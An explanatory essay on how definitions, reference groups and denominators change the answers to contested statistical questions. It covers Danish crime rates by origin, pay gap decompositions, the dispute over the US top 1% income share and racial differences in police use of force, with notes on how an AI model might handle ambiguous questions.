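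Auspurg and Brüderl agreed that many published articles define their question vaguely, but replied that most at least make clear whether the question is descriptive or causal, and that peer review filters out some of the oddest methods.

The two views apply to different tasks. An AI system that gathers ten papers on marriage and heart disease should expect them to estimate different quantities even if their titles match, and it should sort them by estimand before comparing or averaging their results. But different estimands are not evidence that the facts are uncertain, so it would be a mistake to tell a user that "experts disagree about whether marriage protects the heart" because six groups counted survivors and ten counted new cases.

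### Answering, answering twice or asking

Users' questions are usually vaguer than the ones in these studies. An assistant can list the plausible readings, which mostly differ in who is in the group, what counts as the outcome, what the comparison is, and whether the user wants a description, a forecast or a cause. It should then check whether the readings lead to materially different answers. Often they don't, and the assistant can answer without mentioning the ambiguity.

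If different readings of a question have different answers but the context makes one reading much more likely, the assistant should answer that one and state the reading in a few words, such as "counting new cases". If two or three readings are about equally likely and each takes a sentence to answer, it should answer them all. This is generally better than asking which one the user meant, since many users don't know the distinction exists and will learn it from seeing the different numbers.

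The assistant should ask which reading the user means only if different readings give different answers, no reading is more likely in context, and it can't cover the main ones briefly. Asking is also worthwhile before a long task. If a researcher wants an agent to spend an hour analysing a survey of heart disease, first asking whether they mean new or existing cases could avoid wasting that hour.

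On political subjects, how an assistant interprets a question can introduce bias even when every number is correct. If it gives raw rates when asked whether men commit more crime than women, it needs a good reason to give only adjusted rates when asked about immigrants, or the reverse.

### "Do immigrants commit more crime?"

Denmark is a useful case because it publishes convictions by origin. *Crime among refugees and descendants* (Kristensen, 2026), an article for the Danish organisation Refugees Welcome, reports that 98.5% of refugees and the relatives who joined them do not commit crimes, that Danish citizens commit eight in ten of the country's crimes, and that refugees are nevertheless over-represented in crime statistics compared with ethnic Danes. These statements are compatible, but a reader who saw only one could be misled.

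The first difference is how people are grouped. Justitsministeriet's *Kriminalitet og herkomst 2023* (2025), the Danish Ministry of Justice's report on crime and origin, counts people as being of Danish origin if at least one parent is both a Danish citizen and born in Denmark. People without such a parent are "immigrants" if they were born abroad and "descendants" if they were born in Denmark, so the Danish-born child of two immigrants is not counted as an immigrant. An immigrant who becomes a Danish citizen is still an immigrant in the ministry's report, but is counted as a citizen in the statistic that citizens commit eight in ten crimes.

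We can't compare crime rates from that share without knowing each group's share of the population. If foreign citizens committed the other 20% of crimes and made up 20% of residents, they would offend at the same rate as Danish citizens. If they made up 10%, their rate would be 2.25 times as high. The 98.5% figure also needs a comparison group. It implies that 1.5% of refugees commit crimes. If 0.5% of ethnic Danes did, refugees would be three times as likely to offend, even though the vast majority of both groups don't.

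The answer also depends on the baseline. Justitsministeriet uses an index in which 100 is the average, so a group with an index of 231 has 131% more convictions than average. But that average includes the group itself. If people of Danish origin had an index of 90, the same group would have 157% more convictions than they do.

The answer can also depend on how crime is measured. Convictions leave out offences that are never reported or solved, so a difference in conviction rates may partly reflect policing or victims' willingness to go to the police. Counting offences can also give a different result from counting offenders, because a few repeat offenders raise the number of offences much more than the number of offenders. A figure for all offences could hide a difference that exists only in violence or only in theft.

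Age can account for much of a gap between groups without accounting for all of it. Justitsministeriet points out that younger people commit more crime and that descendants are a very young group. As an invented example, suppose that 3% of people of Danish origin under 30 and 0.5% of those 30 or older are convicted in a given year, and that descendants' rates are 1.5 times as high at each age. If 20% of the Danish-origin group and 80% of descendants are under 30, the overall rates are 1% and 3.75%. Descendants are then 3.75 times as likely to be convicted as people of Danish origin overall, but only 1.5 times as likely as those of the same age.

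Somebody planning prison places needs the raw ratio. The age-adjusted ratio is closer to what people usually want to know, which is whether an immigrant is more likely to offend than an otherwise similar native. Adjusting for income too would compare immigrants with equally poor Danes, which helps explain the gap but doesn't measure its full size. Most arguments about pay gaps involve the same choice. None of these comparisons shows whether immigration raises the total amount of crime, which is a causal question.

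If the user is asking about Denmark, a short reply can cover the two most likely readings, the raw comparison and the comparison at the same age. The assistant should look up both figures, for instance in *Indvandrere i Danmark* (2025), Statistics Denmark's yearbook on immigrants and their descendants, and give them side by side. It should say that the figures count convictions, and it should report immigrants and descendants separately. If nothing in the conversation indicates a country, the assistant should ask which one the user has in mind, because no short answer covers every country.

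## Splitting a pay gap into explained and unexplained parts

Comparing Danes and immigrants of the same age removes one reason their conviction rates differ. Economists make the same kind of adjustment to the pay gap between men and women, usually for several things at once, such as experience, education and occupation. They split the gap into an "explained" part, which goes with measured differences between the two groups, and an "unexplained" part, which is the rest. The arithmetic allows more than one split of the same gap, and none of the splits measures discrimination by itself, though news reports often treat the unexplained part as the amount of discrimination.

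The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a version of the method in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression-based version in 1973. Researchers now call the method the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition.

### Two correct percentages from one gap

Suppose the men at a firm have 10 years' experience on average and the women have 8. An analyst fits one straight line to the men's hourly pay and another to the women's. The men's line starts at $10 and rises by $2 for each year of experience, while the women's line starts at $12 and rises by $1. A regression line always passes through the averages, so the men earn 10 + 2 × 10 = $30 on average and the women earn 12 + 1 × 8 = $20, a gap of $10.

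The men have two more years of experience. Those years are worth $4 at the men's rate, so experience explains 40% of the gap, but only $2 at the women's rate, so it explains 20%. Both calculations are correct. The first measures how far men's average pay would fall, from $30 to $26, if they kept their own pay scale but had the women's experience. The second measures how far women's average pay would rise, from $20 to $22, if they kept their own pay scale but had the men's experience.

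For the general formula, write *a* for the start of the men's line, *b* for its slope and *x* for their average experience, and write *a′*, *b′* and *x′* for the women's. The gap is (*a* + *bx*) − (*a′* + *b′x′*). Adding and subtracting *bx′* gives the split at the men's rate:

gap = *b*(*x* − *x′*) + [(*a* − *a′*) + (*b* − *b′*)*x′*], or 10 = 4 + 6

Adding and subtracting *b′x* instead gives the split at the women's rate:

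gap = *b′*(*x* − *x′*) + [(*a* − *a′*) + (*b* − *b′*)*x*], or 10 = 2 + 8

In both, the first term is the explained part and the square brackets hold the unexplained part. With more characteristics, the analyst adds up one such term for each.

The two splits differ by $2, which is the men's two extra years of experience times the extra $1 they get for each year. A three-part version of the method reports this amount separately as an "interaction". It divides the gap into $2 for experience at the women's rate, $6 for the difference between the pay scales at the women's level of experience, and $2 for the interaction. An analyst who uses the men's rate counts the interaction as explained, while one who uses the women's rate counts it as unexplained. The three-part version shows this ambiguity, but anyone who wants a single percentage still has to decide where the interaction belongs.

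### Choosing whose pay scale to use

Economists have proposed several compromises, and Flachaire and Picard (2025) show in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* that the main ones are all mixtures of the two groups' pay scales. One takes the simple average, and another weights each scale by its group's share of the workforce. A third, proposed by David Neumark, fits a single "pooled" regression to everyone, without gender as a variable.

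The table applies these to the invented firm. It assumes that experience has a standard deviation of two years within each group and that the firm has equal numbers of men and women, which makes the weighted average the same as the simple one.

| How the analyst values a year of experience | Value | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's rate | $2.00 | $4.00 | $6.00 |
| Women's rate | $1.00 | $2.00 | $8.00 |
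| Average of the two | $1.50 | $3.00 | $7.00 |
| Pooled regression without gender | $2.20 | $4.40 | $5.60 |
| Pooled regression with gender | $1.50 | $3.00 | $7.00 |

The pooled regression without gender gives a higher return to experience than either pay scale does. Workers with more experience are more often men, and men at this firm earn more for other reasons too, so the estimated return to experience includes some of that other difference. Controlling for who wears a tie to work might "explain" most of the gap in the same way. Flachaire and Picard therefore warn users of Neumark's method against controlling for anything that is correlated with gender but doesn't affect pay. They prove that the method always gives the smallest unexplained part of the standard choices if the pay difference between men and women with the same characteristics is constant, but not necessarily if it varies.

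In their view, the right choice depends on what pay would look like if employers treated both groups alike. If women would move onto the men's pay scale, the men's rate is appropriate. If men's pay would fall as women's rose, a rate between the men's and the women's is better. The pay data don't show which would happen.

Switching the reference group can reverse a conclusion. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, decomposed the difference between men's and women's death rates in intensive care. Among patients with moderately raised heart rates, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men. With women as the reference group, patients' measured condition on admission explained 2.1 points of this gap. With men as the reference group, it explained −0.7 points, so the men's condition seemed, if anything, to favour them. The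 second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but averaging it with the first would hide the conflict between them.

Quintero and colleagues repeated the exercise in 139 subsets of the patients. With ordinary linear regression, one of the two parts changed sign in 27 of them, but only two of these reversals were statistically significant. Reversals were more common with complex machine learning models and rare in US labour force data. So for pay gaps, the choice of reference usually changes the size of the explained part more than its sign. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both versions, which takes an analyst almost no extra work.

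### Dividing the parts among causes

People usually want to know more than the size of the two parts. At the men's rate, the unexplained $6 at the invented firm seems to split into two pieces. The women's line starts $2 higher, which contributes −$2, and the men's line rises by $1 more per year, which contributes $8 over the women's eight years of experience. An analyst might conclude that the firm favours women when it hires them and then rewards their experience much less than men's.

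Now suppose the analyst counts experience from year 5, perhaps because nobody at the firm has less. The men's line is at $20 in year 5 and the women's is at $17, so the starting points contribute $3. The women's average is three years past the new starting point, so the slopes also contribute $3. The total is still $6. Men's pay still rises faster, but how much of the gap the analyst attributes to the faster rise depends on where the analyst puts zero. Occupation creates the same problem, because the analyst has to choose one occupation as the regression's baseline for the others.

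The explained part can also be hard to divide among the controls. Many studies add controls one at a time and credit each with the amount the gap falls when it is added. Gelbach (2016) points out in *When Do Covariates Matter?* that the result depends on the order if the controls are correlated with each other. At a second invented firm, men on average earn $10 more than women, have two more years' experience and are one grade higher. With both controls in the regression, a year is worth $1 and a grade is worth $4, so together they explain $6.

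If experience enters first, its estimated value includes some of the value of grade, because experienced workers tend to hold higher grades. If each extra year of experience goes with a quarter of a grade, a year seems to be worth $2, and the gap falls by $4. If grade enters first, and each extra grade goes with one more year of experience, a grade seems to be worth $5.

| Method | Credited to experience | Credited to grade | Unexplained |
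|---|---|---|---|
| Experience first, then grade | $4 | $2 | $4 |
| Grade first, then experience | $1 | $5 | $4 |
| Gelbach's method | $2 | $4 | $4 |

Gelbach's method takes the value of each characteristic from the full regression and multiplies it by the groups' average difference in that characteristic, so the order no longer matters. It still doesn't show that experience causes $2 of the gap. If workers with long experience also tend to have qualities that the firm never recorded, the estimated value of experience includes the value of those qualities too.

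### American and German figures

*The Gender Wage Gap* (Blau and Kahn, 2017), the standard reference for the United States, used a long-running household survey to follow the gap from 1980 to 2010. The gap narrowed considerably over that period, though much more slowly among the highest earners. In 2010, women working full time earned about 79% as much per hour as men. Adjusting for education, experience and a few background characteristics such as race and region raised the figure to only about 82%. Adding occupation, industry and union coverage raised it to about 92%. The unexplained gap was therefore about 18% or 8%, depending mostly on whether the analyst adjusted for the type of job.

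More recent figures from Germany's Federal Statistical Office, Destatis, show that women earned 16% less per hour than men in 2025 (*Quality of employment Gender Pay Gap*). The figure excludes public administration, farming and firms with fewer than ten employees. *Women are being paid less than men in Germany* (The Star, 2026) reports that women earned €22.81 an hour, €4.24 less than men, and that €1.71 of the difference remained after adjustment. So the adjusted gap is about 6% of men's pay, and the measured characteristics explain about 60% of the raw gap.

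The Federal Statistical Office's *Sustainable Development* (2025) lists the characteristics used in the adjustment: age, education, skill level, occupation, collective bargaining coverage, company size and economic sector. Part-time work, which tends to pay less per hour, also explains some of the gap. IAB's *Gender Pay Gap*, a page from a German employment research institute, describes the 6% as the difference that remains between women and men with "comparable jobs, qualifications and employment histories". That description claims more than the data support. Statistikamt Nord's *Verdienste in Schleswig-Holstein 2025* (2026), a release from the statistical office for two northern states, uses almost the same wording but adds that the analysis had no information on career interruptions.

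Career interruptions could matter a lot. In Schleswig-Holstein, women under 25 earned 3% more per hour than men of the same age, women aged 30 to 34 earned 2% less, and women aged 55 to 59 earned 23% less. Women in the state have their first child at 30 on average, and from about that age their average pay hardly rises while men's keeps climbing. Statistikamt Nord suggests career breaks and part-time work as one reason. But the figures compare people of different ages in a single year, so some of the pattern may exist because older women started work under different conditions.

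The size of the unexplained part also depends on how well researchers measure the things they control for. American studies commonly sort jobs into only 20 to 30 categories and summarise a career by its length, which leaves out details such as when somebody took a break. *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* (Vafa, Athey and Blei, 2024) instead uses a model trained on 24 million résumés to represent each worker's whole sequence of jobs. Career history measured this way explained more of the US gap than the usual summaries did.

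Better data don't remove the need for choices about method. Strittmatter and Wunsch (2021), in *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data*, had records of 1.7 million employees in Switzerland, but their estimates still depended greatly on how flexible the wage model was and how they handled workers with no counterpart of the other sex. If a firm's crane operators are all men, a regression can only extrapolate what the firm would pay a woman to do that job.

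### Whether to control for occupation

Judging by the American figures, most of the disagreement about discrimination concerns occupation. Suppose a firm pays every manager $40 an hour and every clerk $20. Half of the men are managers but only a tenth of the women are, so men average $30 and women $22. The $8 gap disappears once the analyst controls for occupation, but the pay records would be the same whatever the reason fewer women are managers. If the firm refuses to promote women, discrimination caused the whole gap and the adjustment hides it. If the firm offers promotion equally and women decline it because managers work weekends, a study that leaves out occupation may report the women's preference as discrimination.

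People who want to control for occupation usually assume that workers choose their occupations mainly for their own reasons, including how they want to divide their time between work and family, and that pay discrimination means unequal pay for the same work. If both assumptions hold, a comparison of nurses with engineers gives little evidence of how any employer treats women, and the adjusted gap is the relevant one.

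Their opponents hold that discrimination also affects which jobs people get. A woman may be in a lower grade because a manager passed her over for promotion, or may never have applied to a trade known for treating women badly. Controlling for occupation then removes part of the discrimination being measured. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, distinguish the direct effect of a person's group on one decision from "systemic" discrimination, in which discrimination in other decisions adds to the disparity. In one of their field experiments, racial discrimination accumulated over several rounds of hiring. An employer who treats equally experienced applicants alike can still pass on earlier discrimination if previous employers denied some applicants the chance to gain experience.

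Part of this dispute is about which question to ask, and an AI can address that part by giving both figures. The rest is a factual disagreement about how much preferences and discrimination each affect who does which job, though both probably have some effect. Wage regressions can't settle this because they start from the jobs people already hold. Evidence on who applied, who got an offer and who turned down a promotion would help more. It would still leave room for argument about preferences, since a woman may avoid a job because she expects to be treated unfairly in it.

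### Why the unexplained part is neither a floor nor a ceiling

Statistikamt Nord describes the adjusted gap as a kind of upper limit ("Obergrenze") on pay discrimination against women, because the gap would have been smaller if the data had covered career interruptions and behaviour in salary negotiations. That may well be true of those two factors, but the figure is an upper limit only on unequal pay within the same kind of job, and only if no missing factor would widen the gap if included.

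Discrimination in hiring or promotion ends up in the explained part. Suppose such discrimination accounts for 5 of the 10 points that the German adjustment explains, and career breaks account for 1 of the 6 unexplained points, with discrimination accounting for the other 5. Total discrimination is then 5 + 5 = 10 points, well above the adjusted gap. If hiring and promotion discrimination instead accounts for 1 point and career breaks for 4, the total is 1 + 2 = 3 points, well below the adjusted gap. The German pay data don't rule out either case.

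The adjusted gap can also understate unequal pay among people who do the same job. Suppose a firm promotes only its most outstanding women but promotes average men. Its female managers then produce 25% more than its male managers, and the firm pays them 20% less for the same output. Since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, the two groups earn the same, and a regression that controls for grade but not output shows no discrimination.

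The raw gap can also be smaller than the gap between equally qualified men and women. If women in some group were better qualified than the men but earned the same, the raw gap would be zero, even though the women would earn less than equally qualified men. So the fact that young women in Schleswig-Holstein out-earn young men doesn't show that employers treat them fairly.

### Asking what would change the gap

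Newer methods avoid part of the dispute by starting from a causal question. They estimate how much the gap would shrink if the groups had the same distribution of some factor, such as schooling or promotion. Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, argue that the classic method can't estimate this, because its parts are defined by regression coefficients and have a causal meaning only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

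Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, showed how much the answer depends on the exact question. They studied the pay gap between Black and white men in an American survey that began in 1979. The men had taken a test of maths and verbal skills when young, and the survey had recorded their family's income, whether the family was poor and their mother's education. By the men's early forties, the gap in the logarithm of hourly pay was 0.41, so Black men earned about a third less. The table gives the estimated effects of four hypothetical changes, with percentages calculated from unrounded figures.

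| What the change would equalise | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood circumstances | 0.41 | 0.30 | 26% |
| Test scores among men with the same childhood circumstances | 0.30 | 0.11 | 65% |
| Both | 0.41 | 0.11 | 74% |
| Test scores only | 0.41 | 0.14 | 66% |

The second and fourth rows look alike but concern different policies. In the second, Black boys from poor families would get the same scores as equally poor white boys, so any disadvantage from being poor more often would remain. The 65% is a share of the smaller gap between men with similar childhoods. In the fourth, Black boys as a group would get the same range of scores as white boys, while their families stayed as poor as before. This would close the 0.19 gap that test scores account for among men with similar childhoods. It would also close about 0.08 of the 0.11 that childhood circumstances account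 for, because much of the effect of a poor childhood works through test scores. The total is 0.27, or 66% of the original gap, but the estimate is imprecise because the remaining 0.14 has a standard error of 0.10.

Yu and Elwert divide a gap into four parts based on one event, which they call a treatment. They study how graduating from college contributes to the income difference between people with richer and poorer parents, but the method also works with promotion as the event. Suppose men earn $4 an hour more than women, 40% of men and 20% of women get promoted, and promotion would raise hourly pay by an average of $12 for men and $10 for women.

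- The *baseline* part is the gap if nobody got promoted, say $1.
- The *prevalence* part comes from the difference in promotion rates. It is the 20-point difference multiplied by the women's average gain of $10, or $2.
- The *effect* part comes from the difference in average gains. It is the $2 difference multiplied by the men's 40% promotion rate, or $0.80.
- The *selection* part, here the remaining $0.20, is positive if promotion goes to those who would gain most from it more consistently among men than among women.

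Earlier decompositions had no selection part, and Yu and Elwert found that selection plays a role in the link between parents' and children's incomes. Each part matches a different policy. For instance, equal promotion rates would remove the $2 but would not change the baseline gap.

These methods replace the vague word "explained" with a definite question, but they need strong assumptions. In the promotion example, men with the same measured characteristics must be equally likely to get promoted whatever their potential pay, and the same must hold among women. Researchers often show their assumptions in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals*, which studies grant review at the US National Institutes of Health, a missing arrow means the researchers assume one thing doesn't influence another. A causal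 decomposition doesn't measure discrimination unless the researcher adds a view about why the factor differs between the groups. For example, the $2 from unequal promotion rates would be the same whether managers passed women over or women declined the job.

### A three-sentence answer

An AI system that someone asks how much of the pay gap is discrimination should therefore not give the unexplained percentage as the answer. It can still correct two common claims. The raw German gap doesn't show that women earn 16% less for the same work, and it is also wrong to say that the German gap disappears in the official like-for-like comparison, because about 6% remains. If the user means equal pay for the same job, the adjusted figure should come first. If the question is about Germany and doesn't make that clear, the system could say:

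In Germany in 2025, women earned 16% less per hour than men, and about 6% less than men with similar education, occupations and employers. The 6% is the unexplained part of the gap. It may include the effects of things the data leave out, such as career breaks, and it excludes any discrimination that keeps women out of better-paid jobs. The share of the gap due to discrimination therefore can't be determined from these figures, and could be larger or smaller than the unexplained part.

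## How definitions and denominators change the answer: top incomes and police force

Disagreements about the pay gap are largely about which characteristics to hold fixed. The long-running disputes over the incomes of the richest Americans and over racial bias in American policing depend more on what analysts count and what they divide it by. In both, a few choices produce most of the difference between published answers.

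### Two series for the top 1%

The top 1% income share is the percentage of a country's income that goes to the 1% of people with the highest incomes. The economists Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the US share has risen steeply since 1979. *Income Inequality in the United States* (Auten and Splinter, 2024) estimates a much smaller rise.

The table compares the two sets of estimates for the same years. The 1979 figures for Piketty and colleagues are Auten and Splinter's figures plus the reported gap.

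| Top 1% share of national income | 1979 | 2019 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tax, Piketty and colleagues | 10.8% | 19.0% | 8.2 |
| Before tax, Auten and Splinter | 9.4% | 13.8% | 4.4 |
| After tax, Piketty and colleagues | 8.5% | 15.1% | 6.6 |
| After tax, Auten and Splinter | 7.4% | 8.8% | 1.4 |

Both sides find that the share rose, but one rise is nearly twice the other before tax and almost five times the other after tax. Measuring from 1962 instead of 1979 shrinks Auten and Splinter's rise to 2.6 points before tax and 0.2 after tax.

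The two sides agree that the income people report on tax returns has become far more concentrated. But only about 58% of national income appears on those returns. The rest includes health insurance from employers, profits that companies keep, earnings inside pension funds and income that people hide. Researchers know roughly how much of each there is but have to estimate who gets it.

Piketty argues, in The Economist's *Why economists are at war over inequality*, that the flatter series is possible only if untaxed income has been much more equally distributed than taxed income since 1980, which he finds unrealistic. Auten and Splinter have reasons to expect some of this difference, because employers' health benefits have grown and companies' retained profits have become less important. Between 1962 and 2019, the labour income missing from the tax returns of the bottom 90% rose from 4% to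 12% of national income, while the missing capital income of the top 1% fell from 4% to 2%.

### What each choice contributes

The contribution of a kind of income to the gap is its share of national income multiplied by the difference between the fractions of it that the two sides assign to the top 1%. The contribution can be large only if there is a lot of that income and the two sides assign it very differently. In a comment also called *Income Inequality in the United States*, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026) used this method to break down the before-tax gap. Small differences in the totals come from rounding.

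| Kind of income | Share of national income, 2019 | Part going to the top 1%: Auten and Splinter / Piketty and colleagues | Points of the 2019 gap | Points of the gap in the rise since 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnerships' excess depreciation | 2.2% | 11% / 65% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Untaxed S-corporation income | 1.7% | 28% / 56% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tax evasion | 4.6% | 11% / 28% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Earnings inside pension funds | 6.7% | 6% / 10% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
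| Companies' retained profits | 3.1% | 28% / 33% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Sales taxes and tariffs | 6.6% | 7% / 19% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Everything else | | | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 5.2 | 3.8 |

To see what the first row measures, suppose a partnership bought a $1 million machine in 2019 that will last ten years. Tax law let it deduct the whole cost at once, but national accountants might deduct only $100,000 a year. In the first year, $900,000 of the partnership's profit counts towards national income but appears on nobody's tax return. This excess depreciation came to $411 billion for US partnerships in 2019.

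Piketty and colleagues assign this money to people who report income or losses from partnerships. Auten and Splinter assign it mostly according to the depreciation that individuals deduct on their own returns. Only 5% of those deductions come from partnerships, and most of the rest come from sole proprietors, self-employed people such as ride-share drivers. The top 1% receive 60–70% of partnership income but only about 15% of sole proprietors' income, so Auten and Splinter's method assigns them much less of the money.

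According to the abstract on Splinter's website, Auten and Splinter replied in 2025 that their method fits the actual distribution of partnership depreciation better. Piketty and colleagues acknowledge that partnerships with large deductions may have different owners from those with visible profits, such as law firms, which own few machines. They tried several assumptions about the owners, and the top 1% always got between 55% and 72% of the money. Piketty and colleagues have the stronger argument, because all of the excess depreciation arose in partnerships. But accepting it would raise Auten and Splinter's estimate of the top 1%'s 2019 share only from 13.8% to about 15.0%, and more than two thirds of the gap between the two teams' estimates of the rise would remain.

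S-corporations are companies whose profits are reported directly on their owners' tax returns. Auten and Splinter assign the untaxed part of these profits to the owners of ordinary corporations, who are less rich on average because they include pension funds. Newer official estimates of S-corporation profits reduce this item from 0.5 points to 0.3.

Both sides have reasonable arguments about tax evasion. Auten and Splinter use random audits by the US tax authority, which found substantial hidden income among people who report business losses. They calculate that Piketty and colleagues' original method assigned about half of underreported business income to the top 1% in 2014, whereas the audits suggest about 15%. Piketty and colleagues answer that the audits examine sole proprietors thoroughly but mostly leave out income from partnerships and S-corporations. The audits, though good evidence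 about small businesses, are therefore weak evidence about the businesses that the rich tend to own.

The two sides also seem to disagree about what causes the gap between their estimates. Auten and Splinter name underreported income as the largest source, at 2.0 of 6.0 points in 2014. Piketty and colleagues reply that tax evasion accounts for only 0.2 points of the difference in the rise. But Auten and Splinter's category includes legally exempt income as well as income that people hide. The first three rows of the table account for 2.5 of the 5.2 points in 2019 and 1.8 of the 3.8 points in the rise. So by either side's count, the biggest issue is who receives the business income that isn't on tax returns.

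### Pensions, households and taxes on spending

Part of the original dispute was about a mistake. Auten and Splinter pointed out that Piketty and colleagues had counted some rollovers, which move savings from one retirement account to another, as income. Rich people have the largest rollovers, and differences in retirement income added 1.0 point to the gap in 2014. Piketty and colleagues have since acknowledged and corrected the mistake, although Auten and Splinter consider the correction incomplete. The remaining 0.3 points in the table arise because Auten and Splinter assign some pension fund earnings to members of unfunded government pensions. These pensions have no assets, so Piketty and colleagues argue that the pensions can't earn anything.

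The *tax unit*, the people who file one tax return together, has a large effect on older estimates but hardly any on this dispute. In a town of 1,000 married couples, the top 1% of returns belongs to the 10 richest couples. If 500 of the other couples divorce, the town has 1,500 returns and the top 1% is now 15 of them, so the top group's share of income rises although nobody's pay has changed. Marriage has declined much more among ordinary Americans than among the rich, so counting returns overstates the rise in the top 1%'s share. Auten and Splinter count people and adjust for family size when ranking them, which together lowers the 2019 share by 1.6 points. Piketty and colleagues count adults and split couples' income equally, which has nearly the same effect, so the choice of unit accounts for only 0.1 points of the 2014 gap. They object, however, that Auten and Splinter rank families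 by adjusted income but then add up unadjusted income, which can move a rich family with children out of the top 1%.

Sales taxes and tariffs are part of national income, though no worker or investor receives them as pay or profit. Auten and Splinter add them to the before-tax income of whoever buys the goods. Piketty and colleagues instead scale everyone's income up by the same percentage. They point out that under Auten and Splinter's method, a new tariff would automatically make before-tax incomes look more equal.

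### What the government gives back

The gap between the two estimates of the rise in the top share grows from 3.8 points before tax to 5.2 after tax. Government transfers, such as Social Security pensions and Medicaid health coverage, don't explain this increase. Piketty and colleagues distribute transfers in much the same way as Auten and Splinter, and the difference between their methods slightly narrowed the gap in 2014. Transfers did offset some of the rise in inequality, since adding them to Auten and Splinter's series cuts the top share by 0.7 points in 1979 and 1.7 points in 2019.

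Most of the extra gap comes from how the two sides assign collective spending, such as defence, roads and schools, which is about 16% of national income. Auten and Splinter assign half of it equally to everyone, about $4,500 per person in 2019, and the other half in proportion to after-tax income. They argue that this reflects how public services redistribute resources. Piketty and colleagues assign all of it in proportion to income, so it doesn't affect the top share, and they note that most inequality studies leave this spending out. This difference adds 0.8 points to the gap in the rise. Auten and Splinter also count government deficits as taxes that people, mostly the rich, will eventually pay, while Piketty and colleagues treat deficits as neutral because nobody knows who will pay. That adds another 0.2 points.

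### Where the dispute stands

Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2024) called the partnership allocation an error in an earlier version of their comment. In the August 2026 version, written after Auten and Splinter's 2025 reply, they describe it as "in our view indefensible", along with the treatment of S-corporations, unfunded pensions and sales taxes. They accept that people can legitimately disagree about other choices, such as how to assign companies' retained profits.

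Auten and Splinter have also extended their series to 2022. They now find that the top 1%'s share of after-tax income rose by at most one percentage point from 1962 to 2019, and by another point from 2019 to 2022. A chatbot that still describes their finding as "no change" is out of date.

Clarke and Kopczuk (2025) argue in *Measuring Income and Income Inequality* that any comprehensive measure of income requires controversial choices. Tax returns show what individuals earn but cover a shrinking part of the economy. Broader measures require guesses about who receives the additional income. Kopczuk told The Economist that the competing papers now give wide bounds for the truth. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate, a before-tax rise from 9% to 16% between 1979 and 2019, lies between the two series but uses a different definition of income, so it can't show which is right.

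Better data could resolve much of the dispute. Piketty and colleagues call for a register that links every US business to the people who ultimately own it, as some European countries have. It would show who owns the partnerships, S-corporations and other companies whose untaxed profits researchers now assign by assumption. Deeper audits would improve estimates of evasion. Piketty and colleagues estimate that these items account for about 2.2 of the 3.8 points in the before-tax rise. But how to divide the army's value between a cleaner and a billionaire, and how to treat sales taxes, depend on what a person wants "income" to mean, which no register could show.

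### Force per resident and force per stop

In disputes about policing, the most important choice is often the *denominator*, the number an analyst divides by. The table describes an invented city where police use force 440 times in a year.

| | Black residents | White residents |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Police stops | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Uses of force | 200 | 240 |
| Force per 1,000 residents | 10 | 3 |
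| Force per 100 stops | 5 | 6 |

Black residents are more than three times as likely as white residents to experience police force, but stops of Black residents are slightly less likely than stops of white residents to involve it. The first comparison shows how much force each community experiences, and the second shows how often police use force once a stop has begun. Neither alone measures discrimination, because the two groups may differ in how often they come to the attention of police and in how dangerous their stops are.

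The best-known study of the second kind is the economist Roland Fryer's *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force* (2016). Fryer found that Black and Hispanic people were over 50% more likely than white people to experience some non-lethal force in their interactions with police. Controlling for the context and the civilian's behaviour reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. He found no racial difference in police shootings, with or without controls.

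The shooting result surprised many people, partly because they had a different denominator in mind. Police fatally shoot Black Americans at more than twice the per-capita rate of white Americans, according to the Washington Post's count. Fryer's main analysis compared shootings in Houston's records with arrests in which lethal force was more likely to be justified, such as arrests for attacking an officer. Both findings can be true if Black people make up a larger share of those arrests than of the population.

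### When bias decides who is in the records

In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020), the political scientists Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo argued that even the comparison per stop can hide discrimination. Police records leave out the people whom officers saw but didn't stop. If officers need less reason to stop a Black person than a white person, the stops of the two groups aren't comparable. Analysing only stops is then like controlling for occupation when measuring a pay gap, because race may already have affected who gets stopped.

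In the invented city, suppose all 4,000 stops of white residents were made on serious suspicion, and 6% led to force. Suppose 2,000 stops of Black residents were made on equally serious suspicion, and 8% of those led to force, or 160 cases. The other 2,000 stops of Black residents were for trivial reasons, where officers would not have stopped a white person, and 2% of those led to force, or 40 cases.

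The total is 200 uses of force in 4,000 stops, the 5% in the table. The rate per stop makes it look as if officers treat Black residents more gently than white residents, even though they use more force against Black residents in serious stops. If officers had treated Black residents as they treated white ones, they would have used force against them 120 times (6% of 2,000 stops), so 80 of the 200 cases are due to discrimination. Half of those 80 happened in stops that should not have taken place.

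The records may not show which stops were trivial, so an analyst could miss the problem. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo worked out how large the bias would be for different shares of discriminatory stops. They reanalysed the New York stop records that Fryer had used and found that the usual method can severely underestimate discrimination. Their correction assumes, among other things, that discriminatory stops are no more likely to lead to force than other stops. If discriminatory stops tended to turn violent, the usual method could exaggerate bias in how officers behave after a stop.

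Johann Gaebler, Sharad Goel and colleagues replied in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2022) that even when stops are biased, bias in what follows can sometimes still be measured. If the records contain everything relevant about each stop, an analyst can compare serious stops with serious stops and find the 8% and the 6%. That comparison is correct, but it leaves out the 40 cases of force in trivial stops, and Knox and colleagues doubt that police records are ever detailed enough. In a comment on Fryer's paper, the economists Steven Durlauf and James Heckman (2020) argued only that his data give no credible evidence for or against discrimination in police shootings.

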